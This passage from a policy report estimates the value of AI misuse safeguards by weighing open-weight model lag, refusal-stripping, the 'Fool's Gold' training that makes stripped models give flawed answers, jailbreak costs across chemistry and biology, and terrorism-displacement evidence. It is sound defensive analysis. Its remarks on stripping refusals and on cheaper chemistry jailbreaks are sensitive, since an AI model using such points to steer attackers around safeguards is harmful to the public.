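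A safeguard on a hosted model therefore mainly denies attackers the abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in general ability in October 2025. The gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber, it was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true gap would be closer to eight months.

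These lags suggest how long a hosted safeguard remains useful. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one with similar cyber abilities would appear in about March or April 2027. Defenders with trusted access can use that time to find and fix flaws, but attackers already have some capable alternatives. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

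In biology, defenders can do less with a delay of a few months, because nobody can patch the human body like software and some defences take years to build. The delay still postpones the added risk, and every month without an attack has value. For fraud, the delay hardly matters, because much older models are already good enough for the task.

Epoch AI's figures don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology. The gap could be wider if developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data, because removing a model's refusals would then reveal little. The November 2025 update reports evidence that such filtering prevents misuse more robustly, but it describes the technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

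*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a different protection, which trains open-weight models to behave normally until someone strips out their refusals, and then to give answers with serious errors. In tests on eight models, 51–90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27–84 percentage points more than for models without this training. If errors were independent, an attacker who needs five correct answers would get all five about 3% of the time at the 51% rate (0.49⁵).

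This protection suits threats from novices, who usually can't tell which answers are wrong. It is weaker against specialists, and the researchers tested it mainly against attackers who have no other source of reliable information. It also works only on models whose developers adopt it, so an attacker can pick a model without it, including any older model he has already downloaded.

### Metal detectors and kidnappings

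No study appears to have examined what people did after an AI model refused to help them with a weapon. The closest evidence on switching weapons comes from terrorism before chatbots existed.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used quarterly records of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the pattern of attacks changed after governments introduced six policies. Metal detectors at airports reduced aircraft hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased.

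The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* gives Enders's explanation that terrorist groups have limited resources and use them much as a business would. When one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they turn to "other similar types of attacks". Kidnapping is similar to hijacking because both give a group publicity and hostages to bargain with. A group that wanted those things would have had less reason to sabotage a pipeline.

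The number of attacks alone isn't enough to judge whether a policy worked, because the attacks that replace the old ones can be worse. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack rise and fall together. For example, diplomatic incidents fell along with hijackings. Protecting one target can therefore either increase or reduce attacks on another.

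The fall in hijackings is better established than the rise in other attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that reached the same conclusion about metal detectors but described a shift to other kinds of terrorism only as possible. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure. Governments can't introduce metal detectors at random and compare the results, and much else about terrorism changed between 1968 and 1988.

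### Crimes that did not move

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime elsewhere. In 26% of them, crime moved to another place, time, target or method. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had added protection. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction from the measure.

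The 26% is a share of observations, not of offenders. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the figures are meant as a general guide. Fewer than half of the more than 200 evaluations that existed had looked for displacement.

Later reviews support this. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" when police concentrated on small areas, and less likely than a spread of benefits. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

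### How far the older evidence applies

The crime reviews probably understate how often people switch between models, because switching models is so easy. A burglar who finds a street well protected has to travel to another one and learn when its residents are out, while a chatbot user can paste the same question into a rival's website within a minute. The reviews are a better guide to how often people switch weapons, which takes new skills, materials and planning.

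Whether a blocked attacker switches also depends on the kind of attacker. Enders and Sandler studied organised groups with lasting political aims, which had good reason to keep looking for another method. Many ordinary offenders act only when the opportunity is easy. A professional scammer is more like the organised groups, while someone who asks about bombs on one angry evening is more like the ordinary offenders. Both kinds may send requests in the same domain, so a single rate of switching is unlikely to fit them all.

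AI safeguards also differ from metal detectors in that they remove only the model's help, whereas a detector can stop a gun from reaching the aircraft. The attacker can still pursue the same weapon with books, websites and colleagues, as he could before AI. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, a 2023 review, separates defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, which target the terrorists themselves. A refusal is purely defensive and leaves a determined attacker free to try something else, but a report to the police may stop him altogether.

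Safeguards against one kind of AI misuse can also reduce other kinds. If a developer bans someone for asking how to spread a disease, that person also loses the model's help with chemicals and explosives. Someone who gets one refusal may also assume that the company is watching everything he asks. Both effects disappear once he moves to an open-weight model, where nobody can ban or watch him.

### Subtracting the harm from switching

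The basic formula for a safeguard's value counts the harm that the safeguard blocks. To allow for attackers who change weapons, a developer can subtract the harm they go on to do:

*net benefit = harm averted − switchers × added harm per switcher*

When a blocked attacker switches to another kind of attack, the added harm is the average number of deaths from that kind of attack, since he would not otherwise have carried it out. The value lost by wrongly blocking requests must still be subtracted from the result.

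In the invented domains X and Y from the start of the report, AI adds 1,000 and 500 expected deaths a year. Suppose a hardened safeguard prevents 80% of the deaths in either domain, and 40% of the attackers switch to another method.

| | Domain X | Domain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths that AI adds per attacker | 100 | 0.05 |
| Deaths averted by the block | 800 | 400 |
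| Attackers who switch | 4 | 4,000 |
| Added deaths per switcher | 2 | 0.05 |
| Deaths from switching | 8 | 200 |
| Net deaths averted | 792 | 200 |

Switching removes 1% of the benefit in X and half of it in Y, although the same share of attackers switch. An attacker blocked in X gives up a method that adds 100 expected deaths for one that adds 2. An attacker blocked in Y moves to a method that is just as harmful as the first. The share of the benefit lost is:

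*(share who switch ÷ share of harm blocked) × (deaths per attacker by the new method ÷ deaths per attacker by the old one)*

For X this is (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × (2 ÷ 100), or 1%. For Y it is (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × (0.05 ÷ 0.05), or 50%.

If X is the most harmful domain per attacker, attackers blocked there can only switch to something less harmful, but those blocked from Y could switch to something worse. If those who switched from Y chose a method that added 0.12 deaths each, they would cause 480 deaths, more than the 400 that the block averts, and the safeguard would do net harm. Switching therefore weakens the case for strengthening safeguards in one of several similar domains much more than in the worst one.

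A developer could instead strengthen safeguards on both Y and the domains its attackers would turn to, leaving them fewer easy alternatives. This is practical for a small group of domains, such as CBRN weapons and explosives, but not for fraud, where the safeguards would have to cover most persuasive writing and would affect many legitimate users.

Suppose half of the attackers whom the block would have stopped in X get equally good help from an open-weight model. The block then averts 400 deaths instead of 800. If the number who change weapons also halves, to 2, they cause 4 deaths, which reduces the net benefit to 396. In this example, switching models leads to 100 times as many deaths as switching weapons. A developer worried mainly about the worst domain therefore has more reason to worry about unprotected models than about attackers switching to lesser weapons.

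The formula doesn't remove the uncertainty about uplift, so it doesn't settle which domain should come first. With the lower uplift from the earlier example, AI adds only 200 expected deaths a year in X. Blocking misuse in X would then avert 160 deaths, or 152 after switching, compared with 200 after switching in Y. Allowing for switching cuts Y's lead from 240 deaths to 48.

It can also be hard to see that a block in X is working. In an average year, switching would cause 8 deaths, which the police could investigate. The catastrophe that the block prevents would otherwise happen about once in 1,250 years. Anyone who judged the safeguard by a decade of recorded attacks would probably conclude that it had increased deaths.

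### Where a biology block might push people

Toxins are the closest alternative to infectious agents, because they also come from living things and the people drawn to them have some of the same training. They aren't contagious, so an attacker who turned to them would usually threaten far fewer people. FAR.AI counts toxins as biology, but each developer has to decide whether its own biology safeguard covers them. Anthropic designed its safeguard to stop novices, and the safeguard barely hindered specialists who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins.

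Chemical weapons are the most worrying substitute for biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo tried both, so at least one group that wanted mass casualties treated them as alternatives. In FAR.AI's tests, the two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, were also far cheaper to jailbreak for chemistry than for biology. Someone refused help with a pathogen could have asked the same model about a chemical agent and faced much weaker protection.

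A chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than a contagious disease, but attackers who switch to chemical weapons might succeed more often. If a chemical attack is a hundred times as likely to succeed but kills one ten-thousandth as many people, its expected harm is a hundredth of the biological attack's. To know how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost when attackers switch, a developer would need to estimate the chance of success and the number of deaths, which are as hard to measure for chemical weapons as for biological ones.

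People who give up on a pathogen might switch to guns or ordinary explosives, which require the least skill. Western terrorist attacks from 2002 to 2016 killed an average of about 0.37 people each. At that rate, the four switchers in domain X would add one or two deaths a year, fewer than the 8 in the example. But people who set out to start an epidemic may be more determined than the average attacker. If each of the four carried out an attack as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing, they would kill 672 people, and the net benefit of the block would fall from 792 lives to 128. The block would still save lives, but much of its benefit would depend on the police and on controls over explosives.

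A developer can do more about attackers switching to chemical weapons, because it can extend its biology guard to cover those weapons too. Fable 5 rejected all of FAR.AI's chemistry requests before the model began to write, so an attacker blocked in biology would have gained nothing by asking it directly about chemicals. But extending the guard also blocks more chemists, and FAR.AI's reviewers found it harder to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones in chemistry than in biology.
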